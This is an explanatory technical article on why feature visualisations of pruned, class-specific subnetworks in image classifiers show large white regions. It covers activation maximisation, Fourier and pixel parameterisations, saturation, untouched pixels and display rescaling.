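# White regions in feature visualisations of class-specific subnetworks, and what causes them

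## How an image is optimised to excite part of a network

Feature visualisation makes an image that shows what a part of a neural network responds to. A program starts from a plain or random image and changes it little by little until the chosen part responds strongly. Researchers mostly apply the method to image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "dog" or "truck". The chosen part may be one neuron, a whole layer or a subnetwork, which consists of the neurons and weights left after a researcher removes all the others or sets them to zero.

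An image optimised to excite a subnetwork for a single class can contain large bright or white regions. These might show something the subnetwork detects, such as a pale sky behind aeroplanes. They might also result from the optimisation method, the number of neurons in the subnetwork, or how few of its weights remain. No published study appears to have measured these regions or established their cause.

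### The parts of an image classifier

A neuron in an artificial network is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight of that connection, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. The total then goes through a simple function. In the networks that matter here this is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the total when it is positive and zero when it is not. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, write a whole layer of such neurons in one line:

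h⁽ˡ⁾ = ReLU(W⁽ˡ⁾ h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Here h⁽ˡ⁾ contains the activations (outputs) of layer l, W⁽ˡ⁾ and b⁽ˡ⁾ are its weights and biases, and h⁽⁰⁾ is the image. The pre-ReLU activation, the total before the ReLU, can be negative. The ReLU is flat below zero, so a small change in the image does not change the neuron's output when this total is negative.

Convolutional layers apply one small set of weights at every position of the image, which yields a grid of activations called a channel. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, count each channel as one neuron when they divide a convolutional network into groups, so a group of ten "neurons" may contain thousands of individual activations. Channels are also more practical to look at because there are fewer of them. According to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*,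 the classifier InceptionV1 has over 5,000 channels in nine convolutional layers, while individual neurons often number in the millions.

The last layer produces one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum over all classes.

### Activation maximisation, step by step

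The standard technique for making the image is activation maximisation: gradient ascent on the input image, with the network's weights fixed. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced it in 2009. In their survey, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe it as training turned around, since training changes the weights and this procedure changes the input. With A(x) for the response to image x, and R(x) for a penalty on images that look wrong in some specified way, the aim is

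x* = argmax over x of [A(x) − R(x)]

The procedure needs a start image, typically random noise or uniform grey. Some methods begin from an average of training photographs instead. The program runs the image through the network (the forward pass), reads off the activations and combines them into a single number, the objective A(x). It then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the objective would rise if that pixel became brighter. Then it moves each pixel a small step:

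xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂A/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x

The step sizes ε₁ and ε₂ are the experimenter's choice. After the update the cycle begins again with the new image.

A toy example shows how the update changes individual pixels. Take an image of three pixels, each at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and one ReLU neuron with weights 2, −1 and 0 and no bias. Its activation is 0.5 and the gradient is (2, −1, 0). A step of size 0.1 changes the pixels to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5 and raises the activation to 1.0. If the program clips values to the range from 0 to 1, the first pixel reaches white after three steps and the second reaches black after five. Both are then saturated, meaning they are at a limit of the allowed range. The third pixel is untouched. It keeps the grey of the start image, which shows only that the neuron ignores that position.

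In practice, a run stops when the activation passes a threshold or after a set number of steps, which varies widely. Hod and colleagues use 100 steps, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) use 1,000 in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) use 2,560 in *Feature Visualization*. Olah and colleagues also report that the optimisation seems to keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially. A published image is therefore better read as an intermediate result than as the true maximum.

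The penalty R is needed because optimising the activation alone tends to produce fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but resembles nothing recognisable. Nguyen and colleagues list many remedies. Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The α-norm penalises pixels of extreme intensity, so it is the penalty most directly relevant to white regions. Other remedies work outside the formula. The program may blur the image at every cycle, or randomly shift, rotate and rescale it before the forward pass, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. A stronger constraint is to have a second network, a generator trained to produce realistic pictures, draw the image, and to optimise the generator's input code.

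The last step is to display the image. Pixel values between 0 and 1 can be displayed directly, but some programs first rescale them so that the lowest value becomes black and the highest becomes white, however small that highest value was. Hod and colleagues rescaled one set of images this way, but they had computed those images from correlations between neurons and pixels, not by activation maximisation.

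### Objectives for a group of neurons

For a single neuron, the objective is its activation. A cluster is a group of neurons put together by an algorithm or by training. It has many activations, and there are several ways to combine them into one number. Let hᵢ(x) be the activation of neuron i in a cluster of k neurons.

The sum is h₁(x) + … + hₖ(x), and the mean is that sum divided by k. *Learned Features* refers to the mean activation of a channel but gives a formula that sums over positions. Without a penalty, the same image maximises both. With a penalty R, the maximising images can differ, because maximising the mean minus R is equivalent to maximising the sum minus k times R. The same penalty therefore has k times as much weight relative to the activations when the mean is used.

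Hod and colleagues use the L1 norm of the pre-ReLU activations, the sum of their absolute values. For convolutional layers they take the norm within each channel and then across channels. It follows from the definition that a neuron at −5 adds as much to this objective as a neuron at +5, even though the ReLU would turn the −5 into zero. An image that scores highly may thus be one that switches part of the cluster off. (DeepDream, the layer-wide objective behind a well-known series of hallucinatory pictures, squares the activations instead, so neurons that are already strongly active get the larger share of the gradient.)

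The remaining option is to remove everything outside the subnetwork and maximise the class output of what is left, rather than the cluster's own activations. The class output can be the logit or the softmax probability, and the literature disagrees on which is better. Olah and colleagues found that logits gave better-looking images. The usual explanation is that optimisation can raise a probability by lowering the other classes' logits, although they say softmax may just be harder to optimise through. Zhu and Cangelosi choose logits for the usual reason. Nguyen and colleagues see a case for softmax or its logarithm, because an image that maximises the "hartebeest" logit is likely to excite "impala" as well, while softmax favours features specific to one class.

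In a masked network, the choice between maximising the logit and maximising the probability probably matters more, because the other classes' logits also come from the surviving weights. Suppose there are ten classes and the mask leaves the other nine logits fixed at zero. A logit of 5 then gives a probability of about 94%, and the gradient of the probability shrinks towards zero as the logit rises further, whereas the logit itself has no upper limit.

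### Pixel and Fourier parameterisations

The program can adjust an image's pixel values directly or optimise a different representation of the image. The article *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* discusses this choice. In the pixel parameterisation, the red, green and blue values of each pixel are separate variables, and each can change independently of its neighbours.

The Fourier parameterisation describes the image as a sum of waves, from low frequencies for broad changes in brightness to high frequencies for fine detail. The variables are the complex coefficients z = a + bi of these waves, and the image is their inverse Fourier transform, x = F⁻¹(z). Zhu and Cangelosi's algorithm draws random coefficients, converts them into an image, applies a random shift, rotation or scaling, and evaluates the objective. It then backpropagates the gradient through the conversion and updates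 the coefficients instead of the pixels. The usual version also scales the coefficients with weights that, according to *Feature Accentuation* (2024), emphasise the low frequencies. The zero-frequency coefficient sets the average brightness of the whole image, so one step in that variable lightens or darkens every pixel at once. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) presents a stricter version, which fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of natural images and allows only its phase, roughly its position, to change.

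Neither description keeps the values inside the range that a screen can show. Clipping is one solution. Another is the sigmoid, s(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which maps any number u to a value between 0 and 1. Zero becomes mid-grey (0.5), 5 becomes 0.993 and −5 becomes 0.007. Under a sigmoid a pixel never quite reaches white, but it can come so close that nobody could see the difference, and the curve is so flat there that later steps hardly change the pixel. Lucent, a software library for feature visualisation, has a function that applies this sigmoid and can also decorrelate the colours, which means optimising along colour directions that vary independently in real photographs. Lucent uses the Fourier parameterisation with decorrelated colours by default and offers the plain pixel version as an option, so two people who visualise the same neurons may be using quite different optimisers without realising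 it. Hod and colleagues used the pixel version.

### Obtaining a class-specific subnetwork

A class-specific subnetwork is a part of a network that a researcher has selected because it supports the network's performance on one class. Researchers use different selection methods depending on what they mean by "supports".

Pruning starts from the full network and removes connections as long as the remaining network can still recognise the class. Golechha and colleagues automate this with a procedure that recursively deletes edges that do not contribute, leaving one circuit per label. Each circuit therefore still works as a classifier for its class.

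Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, instead learn which weights to keep. They freeze a trained network and give each weight a probability of being kept, initially 0.9. During training, they use these probabilities to sample a mask that multiplies each weight by 1 or 0, and they adjust the probabilities so that the masked network does well on a chosen task. A penalty lowers the probability of weights the task doesn't need. At the end, they keep the weights with a probability above one half. The masks are strictly binary because a continuous mask could rescale weights and so change the function the network computes.

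Csordás and colleagues find the weights specific to one class indirectly. They train a control mask on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and then ten more masks, each with one class left out. The weights that are kept in the control mask but dropped when "truck" is left out are the ones that only "truck" required. This set is narrower than a pruned circuit because it omits whatever the class shares with others, possibly including the edge and colour detectors in the early layers. It may therefore not contain an unbroken path from the pixels to the class output, so activation maximisation on these weights alone may have no gradient to follow.

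With clustering, researchers instead group the neurons first and then test what each group does. Hod and colleagues turn the network into a graph whose links reflect either the size of the weights between neurons or the correlation of their activations. An algorithm then divides the graph into 16 or 32 clusters, with strong links within clusters and weak links between them. They split each cluster by layer and disable the pieces one at a time to measure how far accuracy falls on each class. As size-matched random controls, they do the same to 19 random sets with as many neurons from the same layer, to distinguish the effect of a particular grouping from the effect of losing that many neurons. The method does not guarantee that a cluster will be class-specific, and most of theirs were not.

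The last route is to train the network so that it falls into modules in the first place. Golechha and colleagues fix the clusters in advance, quite arbitrarily, as contiguous blocks of equal size. They define clusterability as the share of the total squared weight that lies on connections within a cluster:

C = (sum of W² within clusters) / (sum of W² over all connections)

Training then minimises the ordinary classification error minus λ times C, which pushes the weights between clusters towards zero. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) earlier tried both a training penalty and a clusterable set of initial weights. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) places the neurons in a geometric space and penalises long connections more heavily. Whether any given module serves a single class still needs testing.

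### The intact network and the reduced network

The usual test is zero-ablation, which sets the activations of chosen neurons to zero. Golechha and colleagues measure accuracy on a class with every cluster but one switched off, to see whether the remaining cluster is sufficient for that class, and then with only that cluster switched off, to see whether it is necessary. Hod and colleagues instead set the weights into and out of the chosen neurons to zero. This has the same effect on the rest of the network, because nothing from those neurons reaches it.

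Hod and colleagues test a cluster by disabling neurons and measuring accuracy, but they make its image in the intact network. There, the signal from the pixels to the cluster passes through every neuron in the earlier layers, including those in other clusters, so the image shows what excites the cluster given all the processing that normally comes before it. In a reduced network, only the surviving weights carry the signal forward and the gradient back, and the image may look different for that reason alone.

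The effect of removing neurons depends on which layer they are in. In a feed-forward network, an activation depends only on earlier layers. If the objective is the summed activation of a cluster in layer 3, removing neurons in layers 1 and 2 can change the image, but removing the other neurons of layer 3, or all of layer 4, cannot. If the objective is a class output, removals in any layer can matter. A caption such as "visualisation of the truck cluster" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows the objective and which neurons the experimenter removed.

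### Cluster size and density

Subnetworks also differ in cluster size and density. Cluster size is the number of neurons (or channels) in the cluster. Density is the share of possible weights that the subnetwork keeps, and sparsity is one minus density.

The example is again an image of four pixels that feeds a layer of four neurons through 16 weights. Three subnetworks of this layer are enough to vary each quantity separately.

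| Subnetwork | Cluster size | Possible weights | Weights kept | Density | Share of all 16 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pair | 2 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Thinned pair | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Thinned four | 4 | 16 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The full pair and the thinned pair both have a size of two, but the thinned pair has half the density. The thinned four also has a density of one half and is twice the size of the thinned pair.

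The last column is included because published figures often take that form. Golechha and colleagues, for example, define "effective circuit size" as the number of parameters in a class's circuit divided by the number in the whole model, and for CIFAR-10 it stays below about one per cent for every class. Such a ratio combines the number of neurons with their density, so the full pair and the thinned four both score 0.5, although the thinned four has twice as many neurons and half the density.

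## What published images of subnetworks show

*Subnetworks and Superposition*, an undated course paper from Brown University, is the only direct report found so far of white regions in optimised images of subnetworks. Anand, Foster and Pandiarajan write in it that "Most generated images have large white spots." They suggest two possible causes, the limited size of their clusters and the sparsity of their networks, but they tested neither and left both to future work. Other reports may well exist, particularly in work on pruning the circuits behind single filters, but for now the only evidence that the phenomenon occurs is this remark about one set of images.

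### The subnetworks behind the white spots

Anand and colleagues studied polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Their main example is a filter (the set of weights that produces one channel) in the image classifier AlexNet that responds strongly to both dogs and stripes. They suspected that separate parts of the network produce the two responses. If so, one subnetwork should keep only the response to dogs and another only the response to stripes, and the optimised image for each should show one thing instead of a mixture.

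To find the two kinds of input, they ran photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, through the network and selected those that activated the filter most. HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points, then sorted these photographs into clusters by the activations they caused across the whole layer. The "clusters" in this paper are therefore groups of photographs, not neurons. In the first of the two guesses, "the limited size of the clusters" most naturally means that there were too few photographs to learn a good subnetwork from, not that small groups of neurons produce white images.

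The subnetworks come from a method called continuous sparsification. The original weights stay frozen, and each weight gets a trainable number m and a multiplier

σₜ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−tm))

where the temperature t rises from 1 to 200 during training. To take an illustrative value, m = 0.05 gives a multiplier of 0.51 at the start and 0.99995 at the end, while m = −0.05 ends at 0.00005. Nearly every weight is therefore either kept or gone by the time training stops. The loss is high when the filter responds weakly to photographs in the chosen group or strongly to photographs outside it. It also includes the sum of all the multipliers, which pushes weights towards removal.

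Anand and colleagues report "3%-7% sparsity". They appear to mean the share of weights kept, because they say their other methods, which stop working below 10%, produce much less sparse subnetworks. If so, the density is 0.03 to 0.07 and the sparsity, as usually defined, is 93% to 97%.

One of those other methods is ActGrad. It scores a filter by multiplying each of its activations a by the gradient of the objective f with respect to that activation, and averaging the absolute values over the H × W positions of the channel:

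S = (1 / HW) Σ |a · ∂f/∂a|

The filters with the highest scores stay, up to a share the experimenter sets in advance. According to the text, the two subnetwork images printed in the paper come from ActGrad. The remark about white spots appears just before them and seems to concern the sparser subnetworks, so other images may have prompted it. Anand and colleagues do not compare the amount of white in the two sets.

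| Setting | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Photographs | ImageNet |
| Network | AlexNet, in one place "Sparse AlexNet" |
| Target | Convolutional layer 10, unit 255 |
| Selection | Continuous sparsification; ActGrad for the printed images |
| Neurons in the subnetwork | None |
| Density | Apparently 0.03 to 0.07 for continuous sparsification; none for the printed images |
| Objective | Activation of the filter |
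| Start image | Random |
| Parameterisation, steps, penalties | None (the software was Lucent) |
| Share of the image that is white | None |

Several entries are ambiguous. AlexNet has only five convolutional layers, so "layer 10" is probably a position in the software's list of all layers, which would make it the last convolutional one. "Sparse AlexNet" is unexplained, and if the starting network already lacked many of its weights, even the "original" image does not show a dense network. The objective could be the filter's activation at the centre of the image, which depends on only part of the image, or its average over all positions.

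The dog subnetwork resembles a class-specific subnetwork, but it supports a filter in the middle of the network rather than a class output at the end. ImageNet has no single class for dogs, only separate classes for breeds such as the Maltese dog and the Border terrier, and it has no class for stripes.

Two further explanations are at least as plausible as the two that Anand and colleagues offer. The first is that the subnetwork may happen to respond strongly to large white areas, in which case optimisation would produce them. Training put no direct constraint on that response. Anand and colleagues report that continuous sparsification sometimes changes the filter's response markedly for photographs outside the set used to learn the mask, and an optimised image is always outside that set. The second is that some of the white may be content, since a stripe detector may well prefer bright bands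 next to dark ones. Anand and colleagues judged by eye that many features of the images belonged convincingly to neither dogs nor stripes, and they may be right, but nobody has tested either explanation.

### Class-specific subnetworks without optimised images

Other researchers have extracted subnetworks that deserve the name "class-specific" much more clearly. Wang, Hu and Su (2019), in *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, did so for every one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, in the classifiers AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50. They attach a gate to each channel in several layers, a number that multiplies the channel's output. Then they train the gates for one class so that the gated network reproduces the full network's own verdict on that class. If the full network assigns probability p to "schooner" and the gated network assigns q, the loss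 is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) + a penalty on the size of the gates

In a toy example with p = 0.9, the first two terms come to 0.33 when q is also 0.9 and 0.69 when q is 0.5. The penalty drives gates towards zero, which closes channels that the class does not need. Each training set contains 1,000 images of the class and 1,000 from other classes. After five passes, Wang and colleagues keep the version with the lowest loss among those with a "sparsity level" below 0.5, which presumably means at most half the channels stay open.

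Their pictures are saliency maps. A saliency map leaves a real photograph, such as one of a fireboat, unchanged and marks the pixels that most affect the class output. A bright patch means that the output is sensitive to those pixels, whatever their colour, so a dark hull can appear bright in the map and a white sky can appear dark. White in an optimised image means that the optimisation made those pixels white, so neither kind of picture can substitute for the other.

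The maps provide some indirect evidence, because most of these methods use the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, as activation maximisation does. Wang and colleagues measured how well six saliency methods locate the main object, first with the full network and then with the class's subnetwork. The error fell in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and both exceptions were in ResNet50. With VGG16 and the plain gradient method, for instance, the error fell from 48.0% to 44.2%. So removing channels did not generally scramble the signal that reaches the pixels. This is slight evidence against the idea that pruning itself makes the gradient meaningless, but it applies only to photographs and to subnetworks that probably keep far more than 3% to 7% of the network.

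The July 2025 version of *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), a study of networks trained to form modules, contains no optimised images. Neither does its forerunner, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024). Both include a figure captioned as a visualisation, but it is a map of one layer's weights, with red for negative and blue for positive. White in such colour schemes normally stands for a weight near zero. The training pushes weights between clusters towards zero, and with four equal clusters, three quarters of the possible connections run between clusters, so much of the map ought to be blank. That blankness is the intended result of the training and is unrelated to white in an optimised image.

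*Neural Networks, More than you wanted to Show* (Hobson, 2022), a series of blog posts, includes pictures of small pruned networks whose input is a pair of coordinates. Every possible input is therefore a point on a flat map, and Hobson colours each point by the network's output. A large patch of one colour is a region of inputs that all give the same output. Unlike a feature visualisation, the map is not an input image and is made without optimisation.

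These experiments still show how much the result depends on which neurons a researcher removes. In *Exploring toy neural nets under node removal. Section 1*, Hobson trains 20 hidden neurons to decide whether a point lies inside a circle, then switches off random subsets. The loss is 0.117 with all 20 neurons. It averages 0.58 when each neuron has a 75% chance of staying on, and 1.03 when the chance is 25%. But switching off neuron 14 alone raises the loss only to 0.119. In *Train first VS prune first in neural networks*, a network trained on spiral-shaped data misclassifies large areas after losing a random half of the neurons in its two middle layers. When Hobson instead removes the neurons whose activations vary least over the training data, the map of the network's classifications looks the same as it did before pruning.

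Hobson's second experiment also includes a correction that zero-ablation lacks. If neuron j has an average activation of h̄ⱼ on the training data and feeds the next neuron through a weight wⱼ, removing it changes that neuron's bias from b to

b′ = b + Σ wⱼh̄ⱼ, summed over the removed neurons

If a removed neuron always had an activation of 0.3 and a weight of 2 to the next neuron, adding 0.6 to the next neuron's bias leaves everything downstream unchanged. Under zero-ablation, the next neuron loses that 0.6. Two subnetworks with identical remaining weights can therefore respond differently to the same image, so a caption should also state the ablation method.

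Some published optimised images come from intact networks, including the cluster images by Hod and colleagues. *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network* (Webb, Lei and colleagues, 2018) presents optimised images for an intact classifier of white blood cells. Neither set can show what removing the rest of the network does.

### What a few chosen images leave open

The phrase "most generated images" doesn't specify how many images were generated. Suppose someone picks two subnetworks at random and both images have white regions. This would happen about one time in twenty even if only 22% of all such subnetworks produced white regions (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). Finding white regions in twenty images out of twenty would be much stronger evidence that they are common, since a true rate of 86% would produce that result equally rarely. Both calculations assume random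 picks, but researchers usually publish the images that best illustrate their point, or the strangest ones, and then the count is almost no evidence of how common white regions are.

The missing baseline is a bigger problem, because some images optimised for intact networks look overexposed too. Anand and colleagues do not specify whether "most" includes images from the unpruned AlexNet. If those also have white spots, the pruning may be irrelevant. The paper also describes only one set-up, a random start image in Lucent. Ten runs on the same subnetwork from different random starts would show whether the spots stay in place, move or disappear, and a few runs with a different parameterisation would show whether they depend on Lucent's defaults.

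Comparing finished images cannot settle the cause either, because the subnetworks differ in too many ways at once. ActGrad subnetworks differ from continuous sparsification ones in density, and ActGrad selects whole filters by a score, while continuous sparsification selects single weights by learning a mask. If the ActGrad images had clearly less white than the others, any of these differences might be responsible. The dog and stripe subnetworks also differ in more than one way, since they come from different photographs and are probably different sizes.

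### Measuring how white an image is

"Large white spots" needs a number before anyone can compare two images. One simple proposal, which is not an established measure, is the share of pixels whose red, green and blue values are all above 0.95 on the scale from 0 to 1:

white share = (number of pixels with min(R, G, B) > 0.95) / (number of pixels)

A 32 by 32 image, the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, has 1,024 pixels, so if 300 of them pass the test, the white share is 29%. Requiring all three colour values to meet the 0.95 threshold excludes strong reds and yellows, which are bright but not white. The threshold is slightly below 1 because a sigmoid's output approaches 1 without reaching it. An output of 0.95 corresponds to an input of about 2.94. The exact threshold is arbitrary, so it makes sense to repeat the count at 0.90 and 0.99.

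The count of white pixels has to use the raw image, meaning the values after any clipping or sigmoid but before any rescaling for display. An almost uniformly grey image with values between 0.40 and 0.60 has a white share of zero. If the display program stretches this range to run from black to white, a pixel at 0.595 becomes 0.975 and counts as white. A white share measured from a figure in a published PDF may therefore be an artefact of the plotting software.

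The white share also doesn't reflect how the white pixels are arranged. It is 29% both for a solid block of 15 by 20 white pixels and for 300 white pixels scattered so that no two share an edge, but only the block looks like a white region. Measuring the largest connected white patch distinguishes the two, because that patch covers 29% of the image in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

The number is easier to interpret alongside two others, the white share of the start image and the white share of the class's training photographs. The start image's share is zero for uniform grey and 100% for white. If every colour value is drawn evenly from 0 to 1, it is about 0.01% (0.05 cubed), or about one white pixel in every eight images of this size. An "aeroplane" image with a white share of 29% is less surprising if the aeroplane photographs average 20% than if they average 2%.

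The cell images that Webb and colleagues use have only red and green channels, so a pixel at the top of its range is yellow and the three-colour test would never detect white. For such images, the same count can use just those two channels, and for greyscale digits it can use the single brightness value.

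## Why optimised images can turn white in any network

An image can have a high white share even if the network has not been pruned. Gradient ascent can drive pixels to the top of their range or leave them at their starting value. Display software can also turn grey into white. These mechanisms are derived from how the method works, not from measurements of published images. The white may also reflect what the network has learned, if it associates a class with a pale background.

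### Pixels driven to the top of their range

A ReLU network is linear in patches. As long as a change to the image doesn't switch any neuron on or off, the objective is a weighted sum of the colour values in the image:

A(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b, with every xᵢ between 0 and 1

Here wᵢ is the combined effect of all the paths from value i to the objective, which is the gradient. Each term contains only one value, so the best image makes every term as large as possible. The best xᵢ is 1 if wᵢ is positive and 0 if wᵢ is negative. If wᵢ is zero, every xᵢ is equally good. Only the sign of wᵢ matters, so weights of 0.01 and 2 both lead to an xᵢ of 1.

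*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) contains essentially the same calculation for images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Each value may change by at most a fixed amount, and the change that raises a linear response the most is that amount times the sign of the weight. The best change depends on the kind of limit, and *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives a general formula for it. If the limit applies to the overall length of the change (the square root of the summed squares), the best change is proportional to the weights. For example, suppose three values start at 0.5 and have weights 2, −1 and 0.1. If the only limit is the range from 0 to 1, they end at 1, 0 and 1. If the overall change is limited to a length of 0.5, they end at about 0.95, 0.28 and 0.52. A plain pixel optimiser with clipping only limits each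 value separately, so it pushes values to 0 or 1.

The value may not reach white before the run ends, though. With a step size of 0.1, a value with a weight of 0.01 rises by 0.001 per step. Starting from mid-grey (0.5), it reaches 0.6 after 100 steps and white (1) after 500. Published runs range from 100 steps to more than 2,000, so the same small weight could produce pale grey in one paper and white in another.

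Penalties also limit pixel values. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) lists extreme pixels among the things that can produce high activations when nothing keeps the image realistic. A common remedy is L2 decay, which penalises squared pixel values and, according to the survey *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018), tends to stop a few extreme pixels from dominating the image. For a linear response, if u is a pixel value's distance from zero, w is its weight and λ is the strength of the penalty, maximising wu − (λ/2)u² gives u = w/λ. With λ = 4 and zero placed at mid-grey, a pixel with a weight of 1 stops at 0.75, and only pixels with weights of 2 or more reach white.

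The derivation's weak point is its assumption of linearity. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that ordinary inputs and their adversarial versions, made by a 3% step along the sign of the gradient, lie in different linear regions. It also found more non-linearity in that direction than in a random one. Going from mid-grey to white is a change of 50% of the range, so the gradient signs at the start don't reliably predict the finished image. Activation maximisation helps by recomputing the gradient at every step, but saturation is still only a strong tendency, and a pixel value can settle between the extremes. For example, the response ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 0.6) rises with a slope of 1 until x reaches 0.6 and then falls with a slope of −2, so it is highest when the pixel is grey.

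### How much white to expect from saturation

A pixel is white only if its red, green and blue values all go up. If every value saturates, and each is equally likely to go up or down independently of the other two, the chance of white is ½ × ½ × ½, or 1/8. Another 1/8 of the pixels are black, and the rest are pure red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta. A 32 by 32 image would then have about 128 white pixels. The earlier example has 300, or 29%, which is far more than expected under these assumptions.

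A much larger share than 1/8 therefore suggests that something pulls the three colours towards brightness together. This could happen in two ways, and the black pixels help tell them apart.

| Assumption about the signs | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, up as often as down | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| All three colours always agree, up as often as down | 50% | 50% |
| Independent, each colour up 66% of the time | 29% | 4% |

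If the colours merely tend to agree, equally often on dark and on bright, a white share of 29% should come with a black share of 29%. If each colour is more likely to go up than down, there should be much more white than black, and even a 66% chance of going up is enough for this. Anand and colleagues published neither share for their white spots, so nobody can yet make this comparison for their images.

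Part of the agreement between colours may come from the software. Red, green and blue mostly rise and fall together in photographs, and *Feature Visualization* recommends decorrelating them for the optimisation. For plain gradient steps, this means multiplying the colour gradient by the covariance matrix of the colours. Suppose each colour has a variance of 1, each pair has a correlation of 0.9, and the gradient at one pixel is (1, −0.2, 0.1). The step is then proportional to (0.91, 0.79, 0.82), so green rises although its own gradient is negative. With the opposite gradient, all three colours would fall, so decorrelation makes the colours change together but doesn't favour white over black.

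This can affect the final image because most runs stop before they reach a maximum. In principle it shouldn't, since a change of coordinates alters the path to the maxima but not their location. Also, under a sigmoid, a green value that gets close to 1 during optimisation hardly moves afterwards, even if the gradient then points towards a lower value.

Random signs also scatter the white pixels among pixels of other colours. If 1/8 of the pixels are white, a white pixel has on average 0.5 white neighbours among the four that touch it. Large white regions need gradients with the same signs across many neighbouring pixels, or a method that makes neighbouring pixels similar.

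### Pixels the optimisation never changes

A pixel that the optimisation doesn't change keeps its starting value, so it appears white only if it started white or if the display makes it white.

A gradient can be zero for several ordinary reasons. A neuron at one position of a convolutional layer receives signals from only part of the image, its receptive field. With three layers of 3 by 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, the field is 7 by 7, which is 49 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 by 32 image. The other 95% can't affect the neuron, so their gradient is zero. This reason doesn't apply when the objective is a whole channel, because a channel has neurons at every position. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* describes the result as an image filled with copies of whatever the channel responds to.

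Inactive neurons can also leave pixels unchanged. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) and both pixels start at 0.5, the sum is −0.5, so the output is zero and so is the gradient for both pixels. The neuron would respond if both pixels were white, but gradient ascent leaves them grey because the gradient is zero. Removing weights also removes paths from the pixels to the objective, so a sparse subnetwork might well leave more pixels unchanged than an intact network.

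*VITAL* (2025), a method that makes an image whose activations resemble those of real photographs, gives direct evidence that something close to this happens. Irrelevant areas of its images stay mostly unchanged during optimisation, and they look like noise because VITAL starts from a random image. Lucent, the library that Anand and colleagues used, has a function for low-resolution start images that draws the starting values with a standard deviation of 0.01. After the sigmoid, nearly all of these values lie between 0.49 and 0.51, which looks like flat mid-grey. If Anand and colleagues started from something similar, unchanged pixels would have left grey spots, so the white ones would need another explanation.

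### Methods that tie pixels together

The account also works best when the optimiser treats every pixel as a separate variable, which many programs don't do. In the Fourier parameterisation, each wave spans the whole image, so a pixel can change even when the objective doesn't depend on it.

A two-pixel example shows this. The pixels are x₁ = cm + d and x₂ = cm − d, where m controls their shared brightness, d controls their difference, and c is the extra weight that the program gives to low frequencies. Both pixels start at 0.5, and the objective is 2x₁, which doesn't depend on x₂. The gradient is 2c for m and 2 for d. With c = 1 and a step size of 0.05, m and d both rise by 0.1, so x₁ goes to 0.7, while the changes cancel in x₂ and it stays at 0.5. With c = 2 and the same step size, m rises by 0.2 and d by 0.1, so x₁ goes to 1.0 and x₂ to 0.8.

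So under plain gradient steps, the extra weight on low frequencies ties the pixels together, while the Fourier transform alone does not. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each variable, usually tie them together too. This weakens the untouched-pixel account, but it also gives another way for white regions to form. The irrelevant pixel in the example ended up much paler than it began, and a few more steps would make it white. A white region in a Fourier image may therefore be spillover from a neighbouring area that the objective does depend on.

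Blurring at every step has a similar effect at short range. If each pixel becomes half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, a grey pixel (0.5) between a white one (1) and another grey one becomes 0.625. *Feature Visualization* points out that blurring is equivalent to penalising each wave by an amount that depends on its frequency. Blurring doesn't change the average brightness, which has a frequency of zero, so it removes confetti but doesn't stop a large area from going white.

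Total variation, the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, favours such areas. A white block of 15 by 20 pixels on mid-grey has 70 places along its edge where neighbours differ by 0.5, which gives a penalty of 35. If the same 300 white pixels are scattered so that none touch, there are 1,200 such places and the penalty is 600, about 17 times larger. Both figures assume one colour channel and a pattern away from the image border.

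With random shifts, by contrast, a pixel outside the receptive field at one step may be inside it at the next. Shifts of up to 16 pixels in each direction let a field 7 pixels wide cover a strip 39 pixels wide over a run, which is wider than a 32-pixel image. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* goes further by feeding the network random crops, which cover about a quarter of the image on average and are enlarged to full size, so few pixels remain untouched for hundreds of steps.

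### White that appears only on the screen

A program that stretches an image between its own minimum and maximum for display applies this formula:

displayed value = (x − min) / (max − min)

Suppose the raw values run from 0.2 to 0.6, and the background is at 0.6. The background then becomes (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 1, which is white, and the darkest pixel becomes black. The network received a light grey background, but the published picture shows a white one.

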